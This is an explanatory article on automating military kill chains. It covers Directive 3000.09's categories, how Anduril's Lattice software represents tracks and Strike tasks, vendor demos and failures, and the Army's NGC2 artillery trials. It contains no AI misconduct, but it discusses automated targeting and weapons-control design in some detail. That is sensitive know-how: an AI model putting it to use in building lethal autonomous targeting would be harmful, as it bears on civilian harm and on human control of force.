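# Machine-to-machine kill chains and the command software sold for them

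## What a kill chain is and what it means to automate one

A kill chain is the sequence of steps through which a military force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. US forces count six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). It is called a chain because a break at any step stops the attack. For most of the twentieth century, people passed information from each step to the next by radio and telephone, and later by typing into chat windows. Command software such as Anduril's Lattice now passes along much of this information. Engineers call a link machine-to-machine when one machine's output becomes the next one's input without a person relaying it. Depending on the product and its settings, the software may also classify the target, propose a weapon or fire it.

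The six steps grew out of a speech in October 1996 by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force. He predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target "anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. By the Kosovo war of 1999, controllers could redirect a U-2 reconnaissance plane in flight. Its imagery went to California for analysis, then to an operations centre in Vicenza, Italy, where officers decided whether to strike and passed the data to aircraft orbiting near the target. This took 12 minutes at best. General John Jumper, who ran Air Combat Command, wanted to reduce it to "single-digit minutes" by connecting the sensors and judging their findings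 automatically.

### Planned targets and targets that turn up

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides targeting into deliberate and dynamic. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners can foresee. They write these into an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions for a set period, usually 24 hours, and they begin detailed planning about 72 hours before that period starts. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late to be included in the order. Either category can include buildings and vehicles, because planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a building may become a target only when a particular person walks into it.

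The steps are the same in substance either way, but the time shrinks from days to minutes, which leaves less chance to coordinate. According to the Air Force, the resulting risks include friendly fire, harm to civilians, two units attacking the same target and the use of a poorly suited munition.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in the Iraq war on 7 April 2003, after someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. Controllers re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a crater at the target. Faster messages and decisions could have shortened the roughly 48 minutes before the bomber turned, which made up about four-fifths of the hour. Saddam Hussein was not killed, and US soldiers captured him that December. A quicker chain might have caught him if he had been there and left, but if the report was wrong from the start,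 it would only have hit the wrong place sooner.

### One launcher, with people in between

Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher leaves a shed near a village, in a war where such trucks fire from the roadside and drive off. The steps in this invented example follow the Air Force's doctrine.

An analyst watching drone video finds a long vehicle under a tree line that was empty that morning, and she types "possible launcher" into a chat window. People have exercised some judgement before the chain begins, because a commander's staff had already chosen this road for her unit to watch. The analyst adds local knowledge to the sighting. She typed "possible" because she has watched the valley for weeks and knows that fuel tankers park there at harvest time.

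To fix the target, the operations centre must confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for a weapon. An officer there diverts a radar aircraft for a second look, and the radar measures the target at nine metres long. The officer remembers that launchers of this type are closer to twelve metres and telephones the analyst. They agree to wait for a better angle, which clearly shows the missile. The call takes three minutes and reveals a mismatch between two sensors that neither sensor's operator could have noticed alone.

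The truck moves off, and a drone pilot tracks it until it goes under a bridge. Two similar trucks come out the other side, and he reports that he is probably still following the right one. Under the doctrine, a crew that loses track of a target may have to fix it again, or even find it again, but this safeguard works only if somebody admits that the track was lost.

The target step can take the longest. Staff officers choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it, estimate the harm to bystanders, and check the strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the positions of friendly troops. Then they ask for approval. In this case, a lawyer asks about a building that is eighty metres from the road and isn't on any list. An army liaison officer says a patrol is due on that road at noon, though the patrol has not yet entered its route in any system.

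Once the strike is approved, a controller reads the coordinates to a pilot. The pilot reads them back with two digits swapped, and the controller corrects him. The Air Force requires the weapon's operator to both receive and understand the engagement order. The pilot looks at the road one last time and could still hold off if children had gathered around the truck.

Afterwards an analyst assesses the strike and wonders whether the truck was a decoy, because it burned too little for one carrying a fuelled missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that after the Kosovo campaign, experts had to visit the sites on foot to learn whether NATO aircraft had hit Serb vehicles or dummies.

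The people in a kill chain make mistakes, and much of what they do only adds delay. They mistype coordinates, skip checking a list when they are tired, and turn "possible launcher" into "launcher" by the second retelling.

### The same launcher, with machines in between

Software can do the relaying instead. A program processes the drone's video and labels the vehicle a launcher, with a confidence score of 87%. It opens a track, which in this field also means the software's running record of one detected object, with its position, motion and supposed identity. It requests a second look from the radar aircraft and merges the two detections because their positions match. At the bridge, it assigns the track to the truck that best matches the predicted speed and direction.

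The software then compares the location with the stored no-strike list and the map of friendly units. It ranks the available effectors (anything that acts on a target, such as a gun, missile, interceptor drone or jammer) and fills in an order for the best one. An officer sees the truck on a map with the proposed weapon and two buttons, and approves the order. The coordinates reach the weapon unchanged. A drone films the result, and another program marks the target destroyed.

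Several of the earlier mistakes cannot happen here, because nobody can mishear a number and the software runs the no-strike check every time. The whole sequence up to the officer's screen might take seconds. But the software makes only the checks that somebody thought of beforehand. The nine-metre reading raises an alarm only if an engineer wrote a rule that compares lengths. The software takes the harvest tankers into account only if they were in the training data or somebody entered a note about them, and it cannot account for the noon patrol until the patrol files its route.

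Uncertainty is also easily lost when one machine passes a result to another. If the next program treats every score above 80% as a confirmed launcher, a score of 87% is handled as certain, and the officer with the two buttons may never learn that there was any doubt. Designers can avoid this by passing the score along with the label, showing where two sensors disagree, and stopping the sequence when a track breaks. Whether a buyer gets these features depends on the engineering and on how much speed the buyer will give up for them.

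### Three things that "automated" can mean

The second version of the story mixes three changes that are worth keeping apart.

The simplest way to automate a kill chain is to automate the transfer of data. Coordinates travel from sensor to weapon without anyone retyping them. Nothing else has to change, and people can still debate whether to strike each target.

Software can also automate a judgement, such as what the vehicle is or which weapon suits it. A decision aid classifies, ranks or recommends but does not itself strike. Orchestration software connects many sensors, decision aids and effectors and assigns tasks among them. Most of the products in the cases below are orchestration software.

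The last is to automate the authority to fire, so that the weapon fires without anyone approving that particular attack. This takes very little sophistication, since a landmine does it with no data link and hardly any assessment of its target. A modern relative of the mine would join a sensor that detects movement to a weapon that then fires automatically. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, described this to Schogol, a reporter for the news site Task & Purpose, as an example of what he believes US adversaries are developing.

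Since the three are separate, a chain can be automatic at every step but one. In the launcher story, for example, the officer's approval is the only human act. Jumper imagined something close to this in 2000: a program that would work out the best package of aircraft, weapons and refuelling to "the 90th percentile of certainty" and then prompt the planner to decide whether to go ahead.

The distinction also helps in reading official statements. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ reported. That is a statement about authority, and it can be true even if software has made every judgement that led up to the decision. The Pentagon has been moving in that direction. In April 2026 it approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le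 Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The value of a final human approval then depends on what the approver can see and whether there is time to question it.

### In the loop, on the loop and the Pentagon's categories

Two phrases dominate the public argument about authority. With a human in the loop, the system cannot strike until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Neither phrase appears in the main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known by its number, Directive 3000.09. There the dividing line is who selects the target:

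- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system is one that, after an operator has switched it on, can choose its targets and attack them with no more human input.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets an operator step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

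Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with the operator-supervised one. A weapon's category helps decide whether senior officials must review it before development and again before fielding. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days; the definitions here are from the 2023 text.

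The semi-autonomous category is broader than its name suggests. Software may detect the truck, track it, identify it, bring it to an operator's attention, choose when to fire and guide the missile to it. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator keeps control of the decision to select the target. A chain whose only human step is target selection can therefore fall within the most restrictive of the three categories.

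The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against one formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one, because an operator selected the group but the group no longer exists.

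Users' choices blur the line further. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", yet in 2023 the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final call to engage, which puts a human in the loop. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets alone, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that its makers or users *intend* to keep from doing so. A drone that can select targets alone but is under orders not to seems to fit both definitions. A change of orders or of a software setting could then move it across the line with no visible change to the drone.

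### Old links and a new market

All of these forms of automation are decades old. US Navy ships began exchanging radar tracks by computer in the early 1960s, through the Naval Tactical Data System. The Aegis air-defence system, at sea since 1983, has a mode that can fire on incoming missiles without a further human command. By the early 1980s, the US Army's TACFIRE computers were taking digital requests from artillery observers and calculating the settings for the guns. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds enemy radars and dives into them, dates from around 1990 and arguably meets the Pentagon's current definition of an autonomous weapon, as Just Security points out.

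Each of these joined a limited set of equipment that its builders had designed to work together. Linking equipment that different services had bought separately took much longer. In 2000 General Michael Ryan, Fogleman's successor, complained that the Air Force had been talking for years about Link 16, a shared radio network for tactical data, and said it was time to put the terminals on its aircraft.

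Around 2019, the Pentagon began to shape a larger plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), to connect the sensors and weapons of every service, so that in principle an Air Force radar could guide an Army missile. The services owned thousands of devices with incompatible data formats and could not feasibly replace them all, so the plan created demand for software that could translate between the devices and assign tasks among them. Companies from outside the traditional arms industry moved in to supply it. The demand has lasted. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), a March 2026 memo made AI-enabled decision-making central to the Pentagon's goal of linking sensors and shooters.

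## Anduril's Lattice: how the software connects sensors to weapons

Anduril Industries, a Californian company founded in 2017, sells drones, missiles and sensor towers, along with Lattice, the software that connects them. Lattice gathers reports from many sensors onto one map and sends orders to the machines that can carry them out. It is unusually easy to study for a weapons product because Anduril publishes the programmers' manual so that other companies can connect their own equipment. The manual explains how Lattice represents a truck, a drone or an order to strike, but not how a particular army has set it up.

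### The map and its records

Lattice keeps a record, called an entity, for each thing on its map. Anduril's *Entities overview* lists three main types. An asset is something a friendly operator or system controls, such as a drone or a camera tower. A track is anything a sensor has detected that friendly forces don't control, such as an aeroplane, a person or a bird. A geo-entity is a point or shape someone draws on the map, for instance a zone drones must stay out of.

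Each record names the program that created it and normally carries an expiry time less than 30 days away. In one of Anduril's sample records, an aeroplane's track expires five minutes after its creation. New reports can extend this time, but if none arrive, Lattice deletes the track when it expires. A truck that nobody has seen for an hour therefore disappears from the map, provided that the programmer who connected the sensor chose a sensible expiry time.

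In the launcher story, a confidence score of 87% could be lost between two programs. Lattice's format can express more uncertainty about where an object is than about what it is. According to Anduril's *Entity*, the reference page for these records, a track can include an ellipse that probably contains the object, the number of times sensors have detected it and a quality score from 0 to 15. The object's allegiance can only be recorded as unknown, friendly, assumed friendly, neutral, suspicious or hostile, and its type is free text. Neither has an accompanying field for a percentage, so somebody has to decide which word to use for a score of 87%.

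A label can still indicate doubt about what an object is. Lattice has specific icons for the types "possible car" and "possible person", but not for "possible launcher". A truck labelled "possible launcher" would get the general icon for an object on land, although its record would keep the label.

A person or a program can also overwrite some fields in a record that someone else created. An earlier edition of Anduril's *Entities overview* gives the example of an operator who marks a track as hostile. The change then appears at the other sites that share the map, so colleagues don't have to repeat the work, but if the operator was wrong, the mistake reaches them too. Another field, in Docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, a code library for Lattice, gives a track a priority, for instance as a threat or a high-value target.

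### Orders in a standard form

Anduril calls an order in Lattice a "task". According to its *Tasks overview*, the "agent" that carries out a task may be a machine, a program, a group or a person. Software can therefore send tasks to people as well as receive tasks from them.

Each machine publishes a catalogue of the tasks it can perform, and Lattice sends it only those tasks. Once someone creates a task, Lattice sends it to the chosen machine, which confirms receipt, starts work and reports success or failure. A person can cancel the task immediately if Lattice hasn't sent it yet. After that, according to Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks*, the effect of cancelling depends on how far the task has progressed. Someone assigned to watch a weapon and stop it if necessary also needs a working link to it.

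In 2025 Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking* listed 19 types of task. Twelve of them fit a step of the kill chain:

| Step | Lattice task types |
|---|---|
| Find | AreaSearch, VolumeSearch, Scan |
| Fix | VisualId, Investigate, ImproveTrackQuality |
| Track | Shadow, Monitor |
| Target | none |
| Engage | Strike, Smack, ReleasePayload |
| Assess | BattleDamageAssessment |

The other seven move drones around, aim their cameras or map an area.

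No task on the list matches the target step, where staff officers and lawyers weigh up the strike. The Strike task has fields for the object to hit, the payloads to use, the time of impact, and the angle and altitude of the approach. It has no field for expected civilian harm or the name of an approving officer, although every task records who created it. A force can weigh up the strike in other software or on paper, in which case the Strike task contains only the outcome. According to the current manual, developers should ask their Anduril representative which tasks they can use, so today's list may differ.

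### A network with no centre

Military radio links often fail because of distance, terrain or enemy jamming, so Anduril runs a copy of Lattice, called a node, at each site. Anduril's *Principles* tells developers to assume that the network will sometimes be down. Each sensor reports to its local node, and the nodes pass the reports on to one another. A base that loses contact with the rest of the network can still use its own cameras and drones.

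Photographs and other files of up to about a gigabyte travel in a similar way. According to Anduril's *Objects overview*, a node looks for a file first in its own store, then on neighbouring nodes, and finally on nodes at a higher level. An operator may therefore be able to see a picture of a track without waiting for headquarters to send it.

A drawback of this design is that two nodes can show different maps for a while. Suppose a truck suspected of being a launcher drives between two bases just as the link between them goes down. An analyst at one base recognises it as a harvest tanker and marks it neutral. The other base's map still shows a suspicious vehicle until the link returns, and the operator there can still send a drone after it. If both bases had depended on a central server, the disconnected one would have had no shared map at all, which might have made the tanker safer but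 put the base in more danger.

In its *Tasking overview*, Anduril offers "strong consistency" for tasks, the orders sent through Lattice. In computing, this term means that every node sees the same version. Lattice also keeps a history of tasks for later audits, but according to the 2025 edition of the manual, the service that runs the map supplied only the map's current state. An investigator looking into a mistaken strike could therefore retrieve the order, but could see the map as the operator saw it only if somebody had recorded it separately.

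### One truck on the way to a base

In November 2024 Anduril demonstrated the defence of a military base to a reporter at its test site near San Clemente, California. MIT Technology Review's *We saw a demo of the new AI system powering Anduril’s vision* (2024) describes the demonstration almost step by step. The exercise began with a truck driving towards the base.

A Sentry, a tower with cameras and other sensors, recognised the truck as a possible threat, and a dot appeared on the operator's screen. The tower recognises objects using machine-learning computer vision that runs inside it. Anduril says the towers sort suspected threats "independent of a human operator". The tower sends the result to the screen by ordinary data transfer.

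If a radar had detected the truck too, Lattice would have had to determine whether the two reports described the same object. This doesn't require machine learning, since programs have matched radar tracks by position and speed for decades. People can merge or separate tracks by hand, and their choice generally overrides the software's. If an operator separates two tracks that a program wrongly merged, the program cannot simply merge them again. But Anduril gives a merge that a node does not share priority over any it receives from elsewhere, so an automatic merge at one base can override a person's decision at another.

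Software can label something a threat using a very simple rule. Anduril's *Auto Reconnaissance*, a sample program that shows developers how to use Lattice, relabels as "suspicious" any track that is not marked friendly and comes within five miles of an asset. This rule would also flag a civilian driving past a camera tower, unless the track was marked friendly.

In the demonstration, Lattice gave the operator the option to send a Ghost, a quiet surveillance drone, to watch the truck. He accepted with a click, and the Ghost flew itself there using the location from the tower. When the truck went behind some hills, the tower's camera lost it, but the drone had already identified it and kept it on the map. This was an easier version of the problem at the bridge in the launcher story, because the second sensor was in place before the first lost sight of the target.

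Then someone got out of the truck and launched a drone, which Lattice labelled as a threat. A second prompt let the operator send an attack drone, which flew out and locked on to the intruding drone. One more click would have sent it into the target. Anduril stopped there because it is not allowed to bring down drones at that site.

A single operator with a mouse could have run the whole exercise, deciding whether to send a camera, send a weapon and strike. The operator would not have been asked whether the truck was a threat, because it was already labeled as one on the screen before the first prompt. The operator could have disagreed with the label but had no reason to in this scenario, since the truck did carry an attacker. A harder test would have included a mislabeled delivery van or friendly drone.

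A British base-protection project called TALOS follows the same pattern as this demonstration. According to the defence publisher Janes, Lattice detects and classifies intruders by itself, then alerts operators and gives them options for dealing with the threat.

### Whether somebody has to click

Anduril explains that, on Lattice's own screen, Lattice creates a task once the details are filled in and an operator presses "Execute Task". Tasks can also be created in other ways, and Anduril allows a task's author to be either a user or a system. Without anyone clicking on anything, the Auto Reconnaissance program relabels a track and creates a task to investigate it, and a simulated asset accepts the task. Anduril's *Sample apps* presents the program's current version as "an automated tasking scenario".

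That program only sends a machine to look. But in the 2025 manual, Strike had the same basic format as Investigate, and it is unclear from Anduril's public documents whether a program may also create a Strike task. A customer's permissions or the weapon's own controls could prevent it. The manual also includes "engagement zones" on the map. Its one-line explanation is that they allow forces to engage something that enters the zone, without specifying who or what would give the order.

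Anduril has been more specific about individual weapons. In October 2024 it announced Bolt-M, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive, and described four decisions for the operator: where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. Chief executive Brian Schimpf has said that a person makes the final call on Altius, a larger drone that can also carry a warhead. In both accounts, which come from the seller, a person keeps the authority to fire and software does much of the work before that. An outsider cannot tell from the manual whether the final call is a fixed lock in the weapon or a setting that a customer could change.

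An Anduril spokesperson also told MIT Technology Review that Lattice Mesh, the data-sharing network within Lattice, "is not prescribing actions or making recommendations for battlefield decisions". This may well be true of the network, but in the demonstration the company had just given, another part of Lattice displayed a prompt offering an attack drone, which was effectively a recommendation. Programs on the network can also influence decisions without recommending anything. Anduril's *Lattice SDK core concepts* suggests that developers build services that match up tracks or use generative AI to summarise them. The program then selects what information an operator sees in the summary.

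In December 2024, Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the same reporter that an AI system controlling an entire decision pipeline "isn't happening", and that US policies would prevent one that worked without people. However, Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons outright.

### What Anduril says about speed

Anduril says in its marketing that Lattice can "accelerate complex kill chains" by running more machine-to-machine tasks than people can, and running them faster. According to the company's profile on Built In, a jobs site, the software "autonomously breaks down operator intent into executable tasks". Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, complained to C4ISRNET, a trade publication, that today there are "too many people" in "too many loops".

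MIT Technology Review describes the arrangement that Lattice is meant to replace. One soldier may turn a camera by hand to look for a drone, then send its details to another soldier who operates the weapon. The message might go through an app about as advanced as AOL Instant Messenger. A direct link from the camera to the weapon will be faster, so this part of the case for Lattice is easy to believe.

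There is also some evidence that one person can direct several machines. At a demonstration in West Texas, a single technician controlled four drones with voice and keyboard commands. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek*, the drones flew a patrol, and one broke away to intercept a simulated enemy and fire a simulated missile. Visitors saw that the software could divide the work among the drones. But neither this exercise nor the one in California compared Lattice's speed with that of a trained staff using ordinary equipment, or measured how often Lattice mislabelled something.

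Brose's complaint also fails to distinguish between two groups of people in the loops. Some only pass on information, and a data link can replace them with little loss. Others, like the liaison officer in the launcher story, are there to object. Lattice sacrifices almost no human judgement if it saves time by removing the retyping, but if it saves time because nobody telephones the liaison officer any more, he loses his chance to object. The speed of a kill chain alone doesn't show which of these steps was removed.

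Anduril has a better argument for leaving people out of the decision when the target is a swarm of small drones. In a November 2025 statement published in Magazine Industry USA's *Anduril Lattice is the U.S. Army's new battle command system*, the company warned that swarms can strike "before human decision loops close". If so, a slow decision is as bad as no defence, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a target such as a parked truck.

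### Rivals and customers

Several other companies sell parts of what Lattice does. Picogrid, a smaller American firm, has added tracks to its software that predict where an object will go next. Picogrid's *Tracks* announced the feature before the software could merge reports from different sensors. Raft's data format, like Lattice's, records when the source last updated an object and lets old objects expire. It can also carry limits on firing. One of Raft's sample records includes the air-defence instruction "weapons tight", which tells crews to fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and a reason for holding fire. Palantir, a data company, is both a rival and a partner of Anduril. Its Maven software combines satellite imagery with other intelligence, and in December 2024 the two companies announced that the military would be able to use Maven and Lattice together. Unlike these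 three companies, Anduril also makes many of the drones and interceptors at the end of the kill chain. Its customers get equipment that already works with the software, but they risk depending on one supplier for both.

The Pentagon has bought Lattice for several purposes, including Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, chose the software for the programme in November 2024. ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024) says an operator will be able to send a team of drones from different makers, once they are connected, to search an area, intercept a target, arrive somewhere at the same time or carry out a strike.

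On 3 December 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anduril a three-year agreement to expand the data mesh. Anduril said in a press release, reproduced in Joint Forces News' *Anduril Edge Data Mesh Production Agreement* (2024), that the mesh was already working across several services and commands. A wider network also gives the company data to train its models on. Three days later Anduril said that "exabytes" of useful defence data were "currently evaporating", and that it would work with Palantir to collect data passing through Lattice, including classified material, and use it to train AI.

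In April 2024 the Air Force picked Anduril as one of two builders of its first drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that will accompany fighter pilots, but it chose RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI to supply the autonomy software for that first batch. The Army uses Lattice in trials of NGC2, its programme for new battlefield command software, and has selected it to direct defences against small drones. The largest deal came in March 2026, when the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. The agreement sets the terms on which the Army can order Anduril's products, so the figure is a ceiling on orders, not a sum already spent. The agreement is a sign of the Army's confidence, but it doesn't measure how well the software performs.

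### The tests that went wrong

In late November 2025 two news organisations reported failures that Anduril had not publicised. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) bears more directly on Lattice than the other report. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a scathing blog post from Law in Action, relays its details. In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice for their autonomy. Boats rejected their inputs, automatically went idle and drifted in the way of other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them in overnight and finished at nine the next morning.

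The number of boats that failed is less clear. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises the same article but says more than a dozen boats were idled, so 30 may be the number the Navy meant to launch. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely, but in a routine follow-up report that the Journal saw, its own personnel wrote that company representatives had misguided the military. Four sailors added warnings of a kind that rarely appears in such reports.

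Stopping is a reasonable response when a machine cannot interpret an order, but whoever sets that default has to consider where the machine will be when it stops. A ground robot can stop safely in an empty field, but a boat that stops at sea drifts, and many boats drifting at once among other vessels are a hazard.

The other failures mostly involved aircraft. Reuters reported that two Altius drones had crashed during Air Force tests that November. Chomsky wrote in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that one fell out of control from 2.4 kilometres over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and another spiralled and crashed. A Ghost X, an uncrewed helicopter, had fallen to the ground during training near Hohenfels in Germany in January. Ukrainian personnel told Reuters that the Ghost struggled when Russian forces jammed satellite navigation. Reuters interviewed more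 than a dozen people, including former Anduril employees and military officials, and described a gap between the company's claims of battlefield readiness and the performance of some of its drones.

Crashes like these can result from problems with the engine, airframe or launch that have nothing to do with Lattice. Jamming is more relevant to a machine-to-machine chain. A drone often works out a target's location from its own position, so if jamming makes it misjudge that position, it can put the target in the wrong place. Even a network that is working correctly will then pass on the wrong coordinates. In the older arrangement, a pilot or analyst who knew the area might have noticed the error, but could also have missed it.

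Other companies have such problems too. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, described further failures in the Navy's tests of drone boats. Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told him that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the systems could and couldn't do.

Schimpf had conceded some of this before the reports appeared. In an interview published by Michigan Public (2024), he acknowledged that operating in Ukraine was a challenge, but he thought the difficulties could be overcome and said that Anduril designed its weapons for quick updates. The company replied similarly in November 2025, placing the failures in the wider context of how it develops products. The Journal took its headline from the company's admission, "We do fail … a lot".

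This defence is fair for the Altius crashes in Florida, because the Air Force was running tests, which are meant to find faults before soldiers use the drones. It is less convincing for Ukraine, where people were relying on the drones in a war. It also doesn't answer the Navy personnel, who had complained about what Anduril's representatives told them as well as about the boats.

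## The US Army's artillery trials: what the speed claims measure

Anduril's demonstrations did not compare Lattice with a staff using ordinary equipment. The US Army came closer to such a comparison in September 2025 at Fort Carson, Colorado, where howitzer crews fired with new software alongside crews using a system from the 1990s. These were the first live missions of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme (NGC2). Two divisions then tried NGC2 in increasingly large exercises until July 2026. Officers and contractors repeatedly said it had shortened the kill chain, but they seldom gave times, and the times they did give measured different things.

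The Army divides NGC2 into four layers, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. The top layer is the applications soldiers use. Below that layer are the data layer, through which the applications share information, then the computers, then the radios and satellite links. Lattice is part of the data layer. The Army asked for about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, nearly nine-tenths of it for the computers, radios and links.

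### Four offices between a target and a gun

A target normally passes through four offices before a howitzer fires at it, according to Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike*. The division's strike cell receives the target from the Army's intelligence database and vets it mostly by hand. It then goes to a second group, which manages the airspace and decides whether to use artillery, another weapon or a method such as jamming. If they choose artillery, the fire control element picks a well-placed unit with enough shells. That unit's fire direction cell then works out how to aim the gun.

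Since 1995 the Army has done its artillery calculations with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), software that replaced charts and protractors. Soldiers found it slow to set up and hard to connect to other systems. Its intended successor, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), is one of the applications in NGC2. The trials therefore compared two generations of software, and much of the difference between them was in getting connected.

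In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril $99.6 million to build a prototype of NGC2 for the 4th Infantry Division. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division, started with artillery because a fire mission draws on nearly everything else. Staff need to know where the target is, who is flying over it and where the shells are.

### Ready in 30 seconds

The first exercise, Ivy Sting 1, ran from 14 to 18 September 2025. According to Heininger's *‘It’s about lethal formations’* (2025), the Army's own account, AXS arrived on Sunday night, and soldiers trained on it the next day and fired with it that afternoon. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* repeats Anduril's claims that soldiers fired 26 live missions and that crews using AXS were "digitally ready in under 30 seconds".

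The time in that claim runs until the crew has a working digital connection. Anduril did not say when it starts. But Ellis described a soldier who turned on his radio, reached the fire direction centre and was ready to fire before his colleagues had finished digging in the howitzer's spades, the metal blades that hold it steady. The comparison was with crews on the old system who "often spent time troubleshooting", but Anduril gave no average for them. It also published no count of failed connections, wrong coordinates or missed targets.

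So the 30 seconds measure how quickly a gun joins the network, which could happen before anyone has found a target. A fast connection is still useful, because the Army has concluded from the war in Ukraine that artillery must move within seven or eight minutes or come under fire, and a crew that spends those minutes fixing a connection may never shoot. A few days before the official live firing, soldiers had spent more than two hours troubleshooting the old system because of a fault in how it counts days.

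Two hours is 240 times as long as 30 seconds, but that ratio compares a fast set-up on one system with a slow one on the other. A fair test would time many set-ups on both. Ellis's story about the spades also suggests that once the connection is ready before the digging is finished, a faster connection won't get the first shell fired any sooner.

People made larger claims about the result as they retold it. On its website, Anduril contrasted a team struggling with delays with another "firing digitally in seconds", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). According to Army Times, Ellis said the tests showed AXS could drastically shorten the kill chain. But Breaking Defense reported that the division used each system to hit one target, and that officials called the exercise a validation, not a stress test. Staff did not have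 to choose between guns, which they would have to do in a war.

An earlier trial offers a better comparison, though without figures. In early 2025 an armoured battalion used NGC2 against an opposing force with traditional radios. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who led the Army's work on the programme, told Army Times that the battalion had a "decisive advantage", and that the two sides were roughly equal once the Army took the new tools away. This trial compared how well the same soldiers fought with and without the software. However, Breaking Defense's *Here's how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform* points out that nobody jammed the prototype's signals.

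### From minutes to seconds

The 4th Division held four more Ivy Stings by the spring of 2026. Before the second, Zach Kramer of Anduril said one aim was to "shorten the time it takes to conduct fires", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). At the third, in December, the division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Some of the software was not ready, but its developers had promised it for January.

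At Ivy Sting 4, in early February, a howitzer fired at a target that the Marine Corps had supplied from its own systems. The Pentagon had wanted this sort of link between services since 2019. The number of data feeds rose from 14 to more than 70, according to Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026). During the Ivy Sting series, simulated jamming cut one cavalry squadron off from the division's cloud. According to Chomsky's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems*, the squadron's commander said that it could still follow the battle and carry out its tasks, and that its data merged smoothly with the division's when the link returned.

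Meanwhile, the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii tested a second prototype, from a team led by Lockheed Martin, in exercises called Lightning Surge. In February 2026 the division's artillery ran fire missions digitally from end to end. Observers entered targets on handheld devices, the data went through a shared platform to AXS, and the results reached the guns over a private 5G network. Bailey's *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific* (2026), an Army article, credits the division with accelerating its kill chain "in just three months". That is the time it took to make the improvement, and the article doesn't give the length of a fire mission before or after it.

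Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control* (2026), published on 1 July after Lightning Surge 4, made the boldest claim, that the exercise demonstrated how AI and shared data "can compress the kill chain from minutes to seconds". It did not define when the timing started or stopped, how many minutes the old method took, who did the timing or how many targets the software got wrong. Lockheed also had a reason to advertise, because nine days earlier the Army had chosen Anduril to lead the common data layer for the whole programme, leaving Lockheed to fit it to the 25th Division's needs.

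### Where nine minutes go

The invented fire mission below shows what a claim like this could mean. The times in the first column add up to nine minutes. In the second column, new software cuts the computation from 60 seconds to 10. In the third, better sensors and data links also speed up finding and locating the target.

| Step | Original (seconds) | Faster computation | Faster finding and locating too |
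|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 120 | 120 | 20 |
| Locate | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Approve | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Compute | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Aim and load | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Shell's flight | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **540** | **490** | **340** |
| Approval's share | 33% | 37% | 53% |

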